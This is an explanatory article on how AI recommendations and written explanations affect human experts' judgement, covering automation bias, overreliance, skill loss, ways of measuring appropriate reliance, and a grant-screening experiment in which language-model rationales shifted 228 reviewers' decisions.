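# How AI explanations and shared models can erode expert judgement

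## Offloading, overreliance and skill loss: what the words mean

Doctors, software engineers, accountants and people who review proposals now make many of their decisions with advice from a computer. Psychologists and engineers have studied how such advice affects human judgement since the 1980s, when it was used in control rooms and cockpits. Language models now also give fluent written reasons for their advice. The terms for these effects are older than the models. Several of them overlap, and writers define some of them differently, but one case is enough to distinguish most of them.

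Suppose a reviewer at a foundation is deciding whether a proposal goes on to the next round, and an AI system recommends rejecting it. If the system gives no reasons, its verdict is a black-box recommendation. If a language model adds a paragraph setting out why the proposal is weak, that paragraph is a narrative explanation. It need not describe how the system reached its verdict. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, makes this point about medicine, where an opaque system produces a separate account of its output that may not match the computation behind it. The doctor then has to check both the output and the account.

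Suppose the reviewer rejects the proposal, as the system advised. Nobody can tell why from her click alone. She may have read the proposal closely and already decided to reject it. She may have leaned towards accepting it, then changed her mind because the system has a good record on proposals of this kind and she knows little about the topic. This is appropriate deference, which means following advice because, on the information available, it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement. Or she may have stopped reading when she saw the word "reject". If the proposal was good and she could have seen that for herself, she overrelied on the system. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice in favour of one's own wrong answer. Her unaided performance is how well she does without the AI.

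### Cognitive offloading

In their psychology review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert define the term as physical action that changes how much information the mind has to process for a task, and so makes the task less demanding. Their everyday examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Applied to AI, cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note or an AI system, to reduce the mental work of a task. The reviewer was doing this long before the verdict came up, when she put the deadline in her calendar and let a spreadsheet add up the budget.

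Offloading is usually a good idea. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and *Offloading items from memory* reports that offloading reliably improves performance on tasks that run into that limit, compared with conditions that forbid it. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, similarly say that doctors in training free working memory for harder tasks by handing over rote ones. A reviewer who adds up a forty-line budget in her head is wasting attention she needs for the proposal.

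The risk depends on which part of the work the reviewer hands over. Abdulnour and colleagues see the danger in offloading complex tasks such as clinical reasoning and decision making. Greengrass also describes *metacognitive* offloading, in which the clinician stops judging whether the AI's output is accurate, well supported and applicable to the case. A reviewer who has the system do a calculation can still check whether the result looks right, but if she leaves that check to the system too, no person is checking the result.

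People do not always choose well when deciding whether to offload a task. According to the highlights of Risko and Gilbert's review, reprinted by Neuroscience News in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, the choice depends partly on people's estimates of their own abilities, which can be wrong. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that people also use an outside tool more when it takes less effort to use. A verdict that is already on the screen takes almost no effort to use.

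### Automation bias and the argument of 1983

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The term comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying simulated scenarios in highly automated cockpits, and described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

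In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer, in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched a map and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

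Yet the students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would keep the aid, and might well be right to. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%, but still followed it over instruments they knew to be perfect.

Overreliance is a behaviour, and automation bias is one explanation for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that overreliance can also come from user error, or from a wish to avoid responsibility for the decision. A reviewer who thinks the AI is mediocre may follow it anyway, because nobody will blame her for agreeing with it.

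The classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws on industrial process control. Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the system and take over when it fails. Monitoring and taking over both require skills that people build by running the process themselves, which the operator no longer does.

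Physical skill suffers, so an operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner and make it oscillate around its target. Knowledge suffers too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when lack of practice has left them with less. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

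Monitoring the machine is also difficult, and Bainbridge called it an impossible task. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator has to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the reviewer, who does not control machinery or have to act within seconds. Bainbridge thought that people who are free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. She also built her argument on other people's studies and did not measure operators' loss of skill over the years. But her point about knowledge carries over rather well. The reviewer recognises a weak proposal because she has judged hundreds of them and found out how some turned out. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that former manual operators who now monitored automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations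 could not be expected to have. The same concern applies to a new reviewer who sees the AI verdict from the first day.

### The four outcomes

Once someone knows whether the proposal was any good, the reviewer's decision falls into one of four cells. (For rejected proposals that day may never come, which is a practical nuisance for anyone who wants to study them.)

| | She follows the advice | She overrides the advice |
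|---|---|---|
| **The advice was right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| **The advice was wrong** | Overreliance, if she could have done better | Productive override |

A productive override is a decision to reject incorrect AI advice. Definitions differ over the proviso in the overreliance cell. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when the person's first judgement was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. To apply that test, researchers have to record the person's judgement before showing them the advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, and adds a row for advice that is about as good as that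 answer, where accepting or rejecting it makes little difference.

Underreliance deserves as much attention as overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results. Underreliance is sometimes the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, human teams failed to take up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

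The table also shows why a high agreement rate proves very little. Suppose a system judges 100 proposals and gets 90 right. One reviewer overrides only the ten wrong verdicts, so she agrees with the AI 90% of the time and gets every decision right. Her colleague follows all ten wrong verdicts and overrides ten of the right ones. He also agrees with the AI 90% of the time, but he gets 80 right, fewer than the system alone. The agreement rate also combines cases where the advice changed the reviewer's mind with cases where the reviewer would have reached the same verdict anyway. Researchers therefore place wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, among real ones to see whether people catch them. The six false instructions in Skitka's experiment were seeded errors.

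Even a caught-or-missed count needs care, because a person can overrely in particular cases even when deferring is appropriate in general. Suppose the reviewer would get 70 of the 100 proposals right alone and 90 by always following the system, and she can't tell which of its verdicts are wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she would probably have decided about seven of the ten cases it got wrong correctly by herself. Those seven count as overreliance once the truth is known, but the same policy gained her 27 correct decisions elsewhere, so deferring was appropriate given what she could know when she chose. She could do better than 90 only by learning to spot some of the wrong verdicts, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* includes that ability in its definition of appropriate reliance.

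### One decision, many reviewers, months of use

The discussion so far concerns one person making one decision. Greengrass distinguishes the acute harm that overreliance on AI support can cause in a single case from the cumulative harm of repeated offloading across many cases, which is a loss or distortion of what the clinician can do alone. A third problem falls between these two and can occur even when the reviewer is careful and has not used the AI for long.

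If five reviewers at a foundation see the same model's verdict on a proposal and all follow it, their unanimous vote may reflect only the model's judgement. This is conformity, and the relevant measure is error correlation, the degree to which different reviewers are wrong on the same cases. Colleagues can outvote one reviewer who overrelies on the model, but not if all five rely on it. Each reviewer may still have deferred appropriately, since each had good reason to think the model more accurate than herself.

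Skill loss, or deskilling, is a decline in an ability the person once had, rather than in effort. It takes weeks or years and shows up only when the person works unaided.

People often cite evidence of offloading, overreliance or skill loss as if it settled the others. Skitka's experiment demonstrates overreliance but provides no evidence about skill loss, because the students learned the task that day and flew only eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a Polish colonoscopy study which found that specialists' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell after an AI system arrived. That finding doesn't show whether they followed the system when it was wrong.

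The clearest example of skill loss without overreliance is a group of accountants that Lenharo also mentions. They had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade, and when they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Yet relying on working software for routine accounts seems entirely appropriate.

### Losing a skill, never having it, learning it wrong

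The accountants had once known how to do those tasks. People may also perform poorly without AI because they never developed an essential competence, which Abdulnour and colleagues call "never-skilling", or because the AI's errors or bias reinforced incorrect behaviour, which they call "mis-skilling".

A trial by Shen and Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic is an example of never-skilling, though it often appears in discussions of deskilling. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Lenharo gives the average scores as 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) calls it a 17% reduction. The same paper adds that the assistant brought no significant gain in speed, and that the engineers who delegated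 the work to it scored lowest. The lower scores don't reflect lost skills, because the quiz tested what the engineers were supposed to learn from the task.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) demonstrates mis-skilling. Participants classified images of imaginary tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and was always wrong on the ten with a 40/60 mix. In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, against 0.69 for students without it. The bad advice increased errors, although students rejected most of it. In a later experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes when they classified the last 25 samples without it.

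Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that warning people that the AI could make errors made them less likely to pick up its bias, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

The difference affects what an organisation should do next. A reviewer who is out of practice needs practice, and a newcomer who never learned to judge proposals needs teaching. Someone who has absorbed the model's bias may feel competent and make no more errors than a rusty colleague, but her errors will fall on the same kinds of proposal that the model got wrong. If several reviewers learned from the same model, their errors could stay correlated even after the foundation stops using the model.

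## Measuring whether deference was appropriate

The agreement rate is the easiest measure of how people use AI advice, because the software usually stores the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's decision. Accuracy is harder to measure, since someone has to find out what the right decision was. Even with both numbers, an organisation can't tell whether its reviewers deferred when they should have.

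Take 100 yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right 80 times, and two reviewers who use its advice differently.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% | 80 |
| **Reviewer B** | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68% | 80 |

Reviewer A gets 76 decisions right by following the AI and four by overriding it. Reviewer B gets 64 right by following it and 16 by overriding it. Both get 80 right, as the AI would have alone. But B corrects 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes and overrides 16 correct recommendations, while A corrects four mistakes and overrides four correct recommendations. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

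Accuracy can also rise without anyone's judgement improving. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the listings. People who saw only the model's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time. People who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with written reasons, were right 66.9% of the time. They followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The fall in overrides may be chance, but there is no sign that people got better at overriding wrong advice. Both groups would have been right more often, 75% of the time, if they had followed every recommendation. Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the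 accuracy of the final decision, so by their measure it rose.

### Telling good advice from bad

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Applied to advice, it separately measures how well a reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones and how inclined she is to follow recommendations in general. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory this way, counting it as a hit when someone follows right advice and a false alarm when someone follows wrong advice.

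The model supposes that each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but some wrong ones look good and some right ones look bad. She follows any recommendation that clears her personal threshold. Her discrimination, which psychologists write as d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on her:

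d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64 and 20% becomes −0.84. A's hit rate is 95% and her false alarm rate is 80%, so her d′ is about 0.80. B's rates are 80% and 20%, so his d′ is about 1.68. Someone who followed right and wrong advice equally often would score zero.

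The general tendency to follow has its own formula:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means that someone follows readily, and a positive c that she is reluctant. A's is −1.24 and B's is 0.

B's neutrality is a fault because the AI is right four times out of five, so he should be more inclined to follow it. If he kept the same discrimination but used the best threshold, then under the model he would follow about 76 of the right recommendations and ten of the wrong ones, and get 86 decisions right. A's threshold is already nearly ideal, and moving it would gain her less than one correct decision in 100, so she can improve much only by getting better at spotting bad advice.

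Real tasks differ in the same way. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people would have gained a good deal just by taking more advice, even with poor discrimination. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive. They scored 88% alone and the AI scored 84%. They were already close to neutral about advice, and the room for improvement was in discrimination.

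A d′ may measure different things in different papers. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 people, participants judged whether a theme was present in a text. The formulas are the same, but the signal is the presence of the theme, so a high d′ means that someone is good at the task with whatever help they had, not that they are good at judging advice.

The figures for A and B could also arise if neither reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a reviewer never looks at the advice and judges 80% of proposals correctly, whether or not the AI is right. He will match 64 of the 80 right recommendations and four of the 20 wrong ones by coincidence, just as B does. A's figures fit an equally able reviewer who copies the AI on three proposals out of four and judges the rest herself. On this reading, A and B differ only in how many proposals they judge for themselves.

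### Recording a first judgement

Asking for an answer before showing the advice rules this out. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed this two-step procedure from older research on advice between people and built two ratios on it:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
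- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all those where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Both ratios leave out the cases in which the AI merely confirmed the first answer.

The reviewers just described, A and B, each disagree with the AI on 32 proposals. The AI is right on 16 and the reviewer is right on the other 16. A switches to the AI's answer three quarters of the time whether or not the AI is right, so her relative AI reliance is 75% and her relative self-reliance is 25%. B never switches and scores 0% and 100%. In a yes-or-no task, relative AI reliance is the hit rate among disagreements, and 100% minus relative self-reliance is the false alarm rate. Both rates are 75% for A, so her d′ among disagreements is zero, although it was 0.80 across all 100 proposals.

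Neither ratio means much without the other. Schemmer and colleagues measured both in a study of 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which means that people accepted right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. These rates are almost equal, so people were mostly just reluctant to change their minds, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

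*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts the ratios to advice from language models and also divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The hotel-review participants would score about 1.05, where 1 means following right and wrong advice equally often. However, someone who follows 4% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice gets the same score as someone who follows 80% and 40%.

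Across ten datasets and more than 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance to adopt the AI's answer, though people were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI was right and contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong and contradicted their right answer, they kept their own 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43. The AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%, so underreliance caused about 14 errors per 100 decisions and overreliance fewer than three.

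Those averages are partly estimates. In four of the ten sets, nobody had recorded a first answer from the people who received advice. Berger and colleagues used a separate group without AI to estimate how many people would have disagreed with each recommendation, then measured how far the advised group had moved towards it. In the two colonoscopy sets, the same doctors judged the same videos with and without advice, at least two weeks apart. Some doctors would probably have changed their minds in that time anyway, and the calculation counts those changes as responses to the AI.

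Asking reviewers to record an answer before they see the AI's verdict also changes the task. They have to at least look at the proposal, which they may not do if the verdict is there when they open the file. A good score in the two-step version could therefore overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work.

Two answers also don't show what the person did between them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, argue that measures based on outcomes can't separate active, rational reliance from passive compliance. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and pasting of 77 people who used it to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task details at the start and paste in whole sections, while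 those who caught more tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted. These are correlations, and careful scrolling doesn't prove careful thought, but the logs are at least evidence of how people checked the answers.

### Comparison with an ideal user

The measures described so far judge a decision by its outcome, but whether deference was appropriate depends on what the reviewer could know at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an imaginary ideal user. This user sees the case, the AI's recommendation and the person's first answer. She knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, but not which one is right, and she picks the more likely one.

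Guo and colleagues wanted to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the advice too little. But researchers who counted individual errors in such experiments found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed the advice too much.

Suppose 16 of the 32 disagreements concern engineering proposals, where the AI is right 12 times, and the other 16 concern community projects, where the reviewer is right 12 times. The ideal user follows the AI on engineering and the reviewer on community projects, and gets 24 of the 32 right. Adding the 64 proposals that the AI and the reviewer both judged correctly gives the *rational benchmark* of 88. The *rational baseline* is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following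 it, which is 80 here. Combining the two sources of judgement can therefore add at most eight correct decisions.

A follows the AI in 24 of the 32 disagreements and scores 80. To find out why she falls short of 88, Guo and colleagues would calculate the best score possible for someone who has to follow the AI exactly that often. An ideal user would follow it on all 16 engineering proposals and eight of the community projects, and would score 84. A's *reliance loss* is the four decisions between 88 and 84, which she loses by following too often. Her *discrimination loss* is the four between 84 and 80, which she loses by following on the wrong proposals. B never follows the AI, which limits him to a score of 80, so his loss is all reliance loss.

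Working out what an ideal user could have known is hard. When the AI's proposals fall into a few broad types, a researcher can count how often the AI was right on each. This isn't possible if every case is a different text, and a benchmark fitted to the observed answers will be too high because it counts chance patterns as things the user could have known. Guo and colleagues use that benchmark as an upper bound, and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and testing the result on data they held back.

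They then reanalysed three experiments. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations hadn't improved their results, and the original researchers suspected overreliance. People followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this barely lowered their accuracy. They fell short of the ideal user mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have helped. In another experiment, people again tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that even the ideal user gained almost nothing from their first answers. Participants had no realistic chance of beating the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether they could use it well.

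### Where the right answers come from

Every measure except the agreement rate depends on an answer key, and the later ones ask more of it.

| Measure | What researchers must record | What it assumes about the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Advice and final decision | Nothing |
| Accuracy | Also the right answer | Each case has one, and all mistakes cost the same |
| d′ and c | The same as accuracy | The key sorts advice reliably into right and wrong |
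| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Also a first answer | The key is reliable on the disputed cases in particular |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Also the information people saw and the payoff for each outcome | What people saw carries some information about the answer, and researchers can estimate how much |

Small errors in the key greatly distort the results because wrong advice is rare. If one answer in ten is wrong at random in the key for B's 100 decisions, eight of the AI's 80 right recommendations count as wrong, and B followed most of them. Without any change in his behaviour, he appears to follow 38% of wrong advice instead of 20%, and his d′ drops from 1.68 to about 1.08.

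The experiments' answer keys came from very different sources. For the colonoscopy videos, the key came from laboratory analysis of the tissue. For the hotel reviews, the researchers knew which ones were fake because crowd workers had written them for the purpose. For the used cars, Mishra and colleagues asked three automotive experts, who had not seen the AI's advice. A foundation would often have to settle for a similar panel, and it should keep the AI's verdicts from the panel too. Otherwise the panel may repeat the AI's mistakes, and reviewers who correctly overrode them will look wrong.

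The payoff rule can also change the conclusion. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. With AI advice, they outperformed the human-only baseline when the researchers scored their probability estimates, but only roughly matched it when the researchers scored yes-or-no answers.

### What the syntheses have found

Meta-analyses of experiments on people working with AI have mostly pooled accuracy and similar scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better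 alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who classified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. That seems plausible, but these averages don't distinguish poor judgement about when to trust the AI from a general reluctance to follow it.

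Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results are best read as a historical baseline. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and find much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The latter gap looks larger than the one from 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

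AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so its exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. As the used-car experiment showed, such a gain can come entirely from people following the AI more often. To find out whether people would have done even better by always following the AI, researchers also have to test the AI alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that did.

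## An experiment with 228 reviewers: what written reasons did to their decisions

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology projects with a social purpose. It received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff normally reject about half before any outside judge sees them. That spring, Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School, Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and six colleagues used this first round to test what happens when a language model gives reviewers written reasons along with its advice. Their account of this one experiment has gone through three main versions, and the conclusions have changed.

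### The task and the advice

The first version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the task. Reviewers decided whether each proposal should go on to the next round, using MIT Solve's five criteria:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The project has at least reached the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the question that the competition set.
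4. Technology powers it.
5. It is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

Failing any one of these is enough for rejection. MIT Solve's staff regard the second, third and fourth criteria as objective and the other two as subjective, and the researchers adopted that division. The division is rough, since applying the fourth criterion, for example, requires judging whether the project would still work without its technology.

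The researchers picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 that competed in the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. GPT-4 assessed each proposal on each criterion separately, using one earlier proposal that had passed and one that had failed as examples. It wrote out its reasoning before giving a probability that the proposal met the criterion, so the reasoning could influence the score. Lane and colleagues warn, however, that the reasoning isn't a record of how the model reached its decision.

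The researchers counted anything under 75% on any criterion as a recommendation to reject. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. The prompt also told GPT-4 to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion. These rules made the recommendations strict, with 20 proposals passed and 28 rejected, 11 of them on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

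### Who the reviewers were and what they saw

Of the 228 reviewers, 72 were experts: 20 members of MIT Solve's staff and 52 of its judges and affiliates. The other 156, whom the researchers call community screeners, were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students and recent graduates from an international leadership programme. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 as "experienced evaluators", but more than two thirds were students or recent graduates.

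The experiment had three conditions. In one, reviewers had no AI advice. In the black-box condition, they saw whether the AI would pass or fail the proposal on each criterion. In the narrative condition, they also saw a rationale of around 200 words for each verdict, so the two AI conditions differed only in the written reasons.

Each reviewer worked in two of the three conditions and judged between five and 15 proposals in each. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the six possible sequences, such as no AI and then narratives, or narratives and then black-box advice. They could therefore compare many reviewers' decisions in one condition with the same person's decisions in another, which matters because some people pass far more proposals than others. They collected 3,002 decisions, about 62 for each proposal.

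Reviewers had two and a half minutes per proposal, timed by a countdown. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the reviewers who got no advice had some help from AI.

Reviewers decided about 25 seconds faster in the second half of the session and passed roughly five percentage points fewer proposals. The random order stops this from favouring any one condition, but it doesn't rule out carry-over between conditions. A reviewer who has just seen the AI reject one proposal after another may stay strict when she next works alone. Her unaided decisions would then look more like the AI's, and the measured effect of the advice would be too small.

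### Where the written reasons made a difference

The first version's main finding was that reviewers with AI advice were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. They passed 68% of proposals without AI, 62% with black-box advice and 57% with narratives. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, which summarised this version for managers, presented the change as a gain in rigour. But the AI recommended passing only 42%, so reviewers who moved towards its advice would have become stricter whether or not the advice was right.

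Agreement with the AI varied much more between kinds of advice than between the two AI conditions. In the "no AI" column, agreement means that reviewers reached the same verdict as the AI without having seen it.

| The AI's advice | Proposals | Agreement, no AI | Agreement, black-box | Agreement, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
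| Reject on subjective criteria | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All advice | 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The written reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, where they raised agreement by about 12 points over black-box advice. The three-point difference for rejections based on objective criteria could easily be due to chance.

This explains why later accounts of the study say both that agreement was about the same in the two AI conditions and that narratives made people more compliant. The overall rate is an average over many decisions that the narratives did not affect and a smaller number that they did. A 12-point rise on 17 of the 48 proposals adds about four points to overall agreement, and the small fall on objective rejections takes away just under one, leaving about three. The table shows only two because the black-box reviewers happened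 to judge slightly more of the proposals for which the AI recommended a pass, where agreement was high for everyone.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the latest version by the consultancy Okoone, adds a third figure, saying that reviewers "accepted" the AI's recommendations 67% of the time. In the first version, 67% is the average for all three conditions, including reviewers who never saw a recommendation and so could not have accepted one.

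The evidence for the narrative effect is fairly good for subjective rejections but weaker for all decisions together. Lane and colleagues cite a statistical test as showing that the two AI conditions had different overall pass rates, but that test can only show that the three conditions were not all the same. When they compare reviewers with themselves, the overall difference between narrative and black-box advice shrinks from five points to three, which is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. In the same comparison, the difference on subjective rejections stays at nearly 12 points, with a wider margin of error.

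### Advice to reject and advice to pass

Advice to reject changed more decisions than advice to pass. Black-box advice raised agreement with the AI's rejections by 22 points compared with when reviewers worked alone, and narratives raised it by 27. Each raised agreement with the AI's passes by only ten points.

Part of this asymmetry comes from how the reviewers behaved without the AI. They already passed 78% of the proposals that the AI recommended passing, so advice to pass could change at most 22 decisions in 100, and it changed ten, or nearly half. They rejected only 38% of the proposals that the AI recommended rejecting, which left 62 decisions in 100 to change, and black-box advice changed about a third of those. By this measure, reviewers were at least as easy to persuade to pass a proposal as to reject one. When an AI is stricter than the people it advises, most of the decisions it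 changes will be from pass to reject.

The effect of adding written reasons is harder to explain this way. On subjective rejections, black-box advice changed 27% of the decisions it could have changed, while advice with written reasons changed 42%. On passes, advice with written reasons changed no more decisions than black-box advice did.

According to Okoone, the researchers connect the pattern with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Okoone adds that a rejection can also feel easier to justify, since it commits nobody to spending anything. That may be part of the answer, but a written case against a proposal is bad news whichever criterion it concerns, and on objective criteria the written case added nothing. (Reviewers with black-box advice already agreed with 82% of those rejections, so there was less left for it to add.)

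The researchers' interviews suggest another explanation. Reviewers said they gave proposals the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear objective reason to reject them. If the AI's objection is that a project has no prototype, a reviewer can check the application for one without reading a 200-word rationale. If the objection is only that the project isn't good enough, she has nothing to check and may well keep her own opinion. A paragraph about vague goals and a thin business plan gives her a reason to reject it.

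Expertise did not protect reviewers from the influence of written reasons on subjective rejections. Black-box advice lowered the experts' pass rate by 12 percentage points, and advice with a narrative lowered it by 27. For non-experts, the figures were 23 and 34. The experts may have been harder to sway in general, though the data are too noisy to be sure. Written reasons increased the effect at least as much for experts as for non-experts. The two groups did differ when the AI recommended passing a proposal and gave its reasons, which raised the non-experts' pass rate by 16 points and the experts' by only three.

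### Did the advice improve the decisions?

None of this shows whether the reviewers were right to follow the AI. To judge that, the researchers needed a standard of quality, and the three versions differ most on that standard.

In the first version, MIT Solve judges rated the 48 proposals separately on four qualities. The researchers then compared the judges' ratings of the proposals that reviewers passed with their ratings of the proposals that reviewers rejected. A bigger gap in favor of the passed proposals means better selection.

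| Quality the judges rated | Gap, no AI | Gap, black-box | Gap, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Lane and colleagues concluded that reviewers with black-box advice selected better proposals than reviewers working alone or with narratives. Their figures support only the comparison with working alone. Both kinds of advice improved selection over working alone, though the gain on impact is uncertain for narratives. Black-box advice did better than narratives on three qualities and slightly worse on feasibility, but the largest difference between them is less than 0.07, or a little over one standard error, which is too small to tell which was better.

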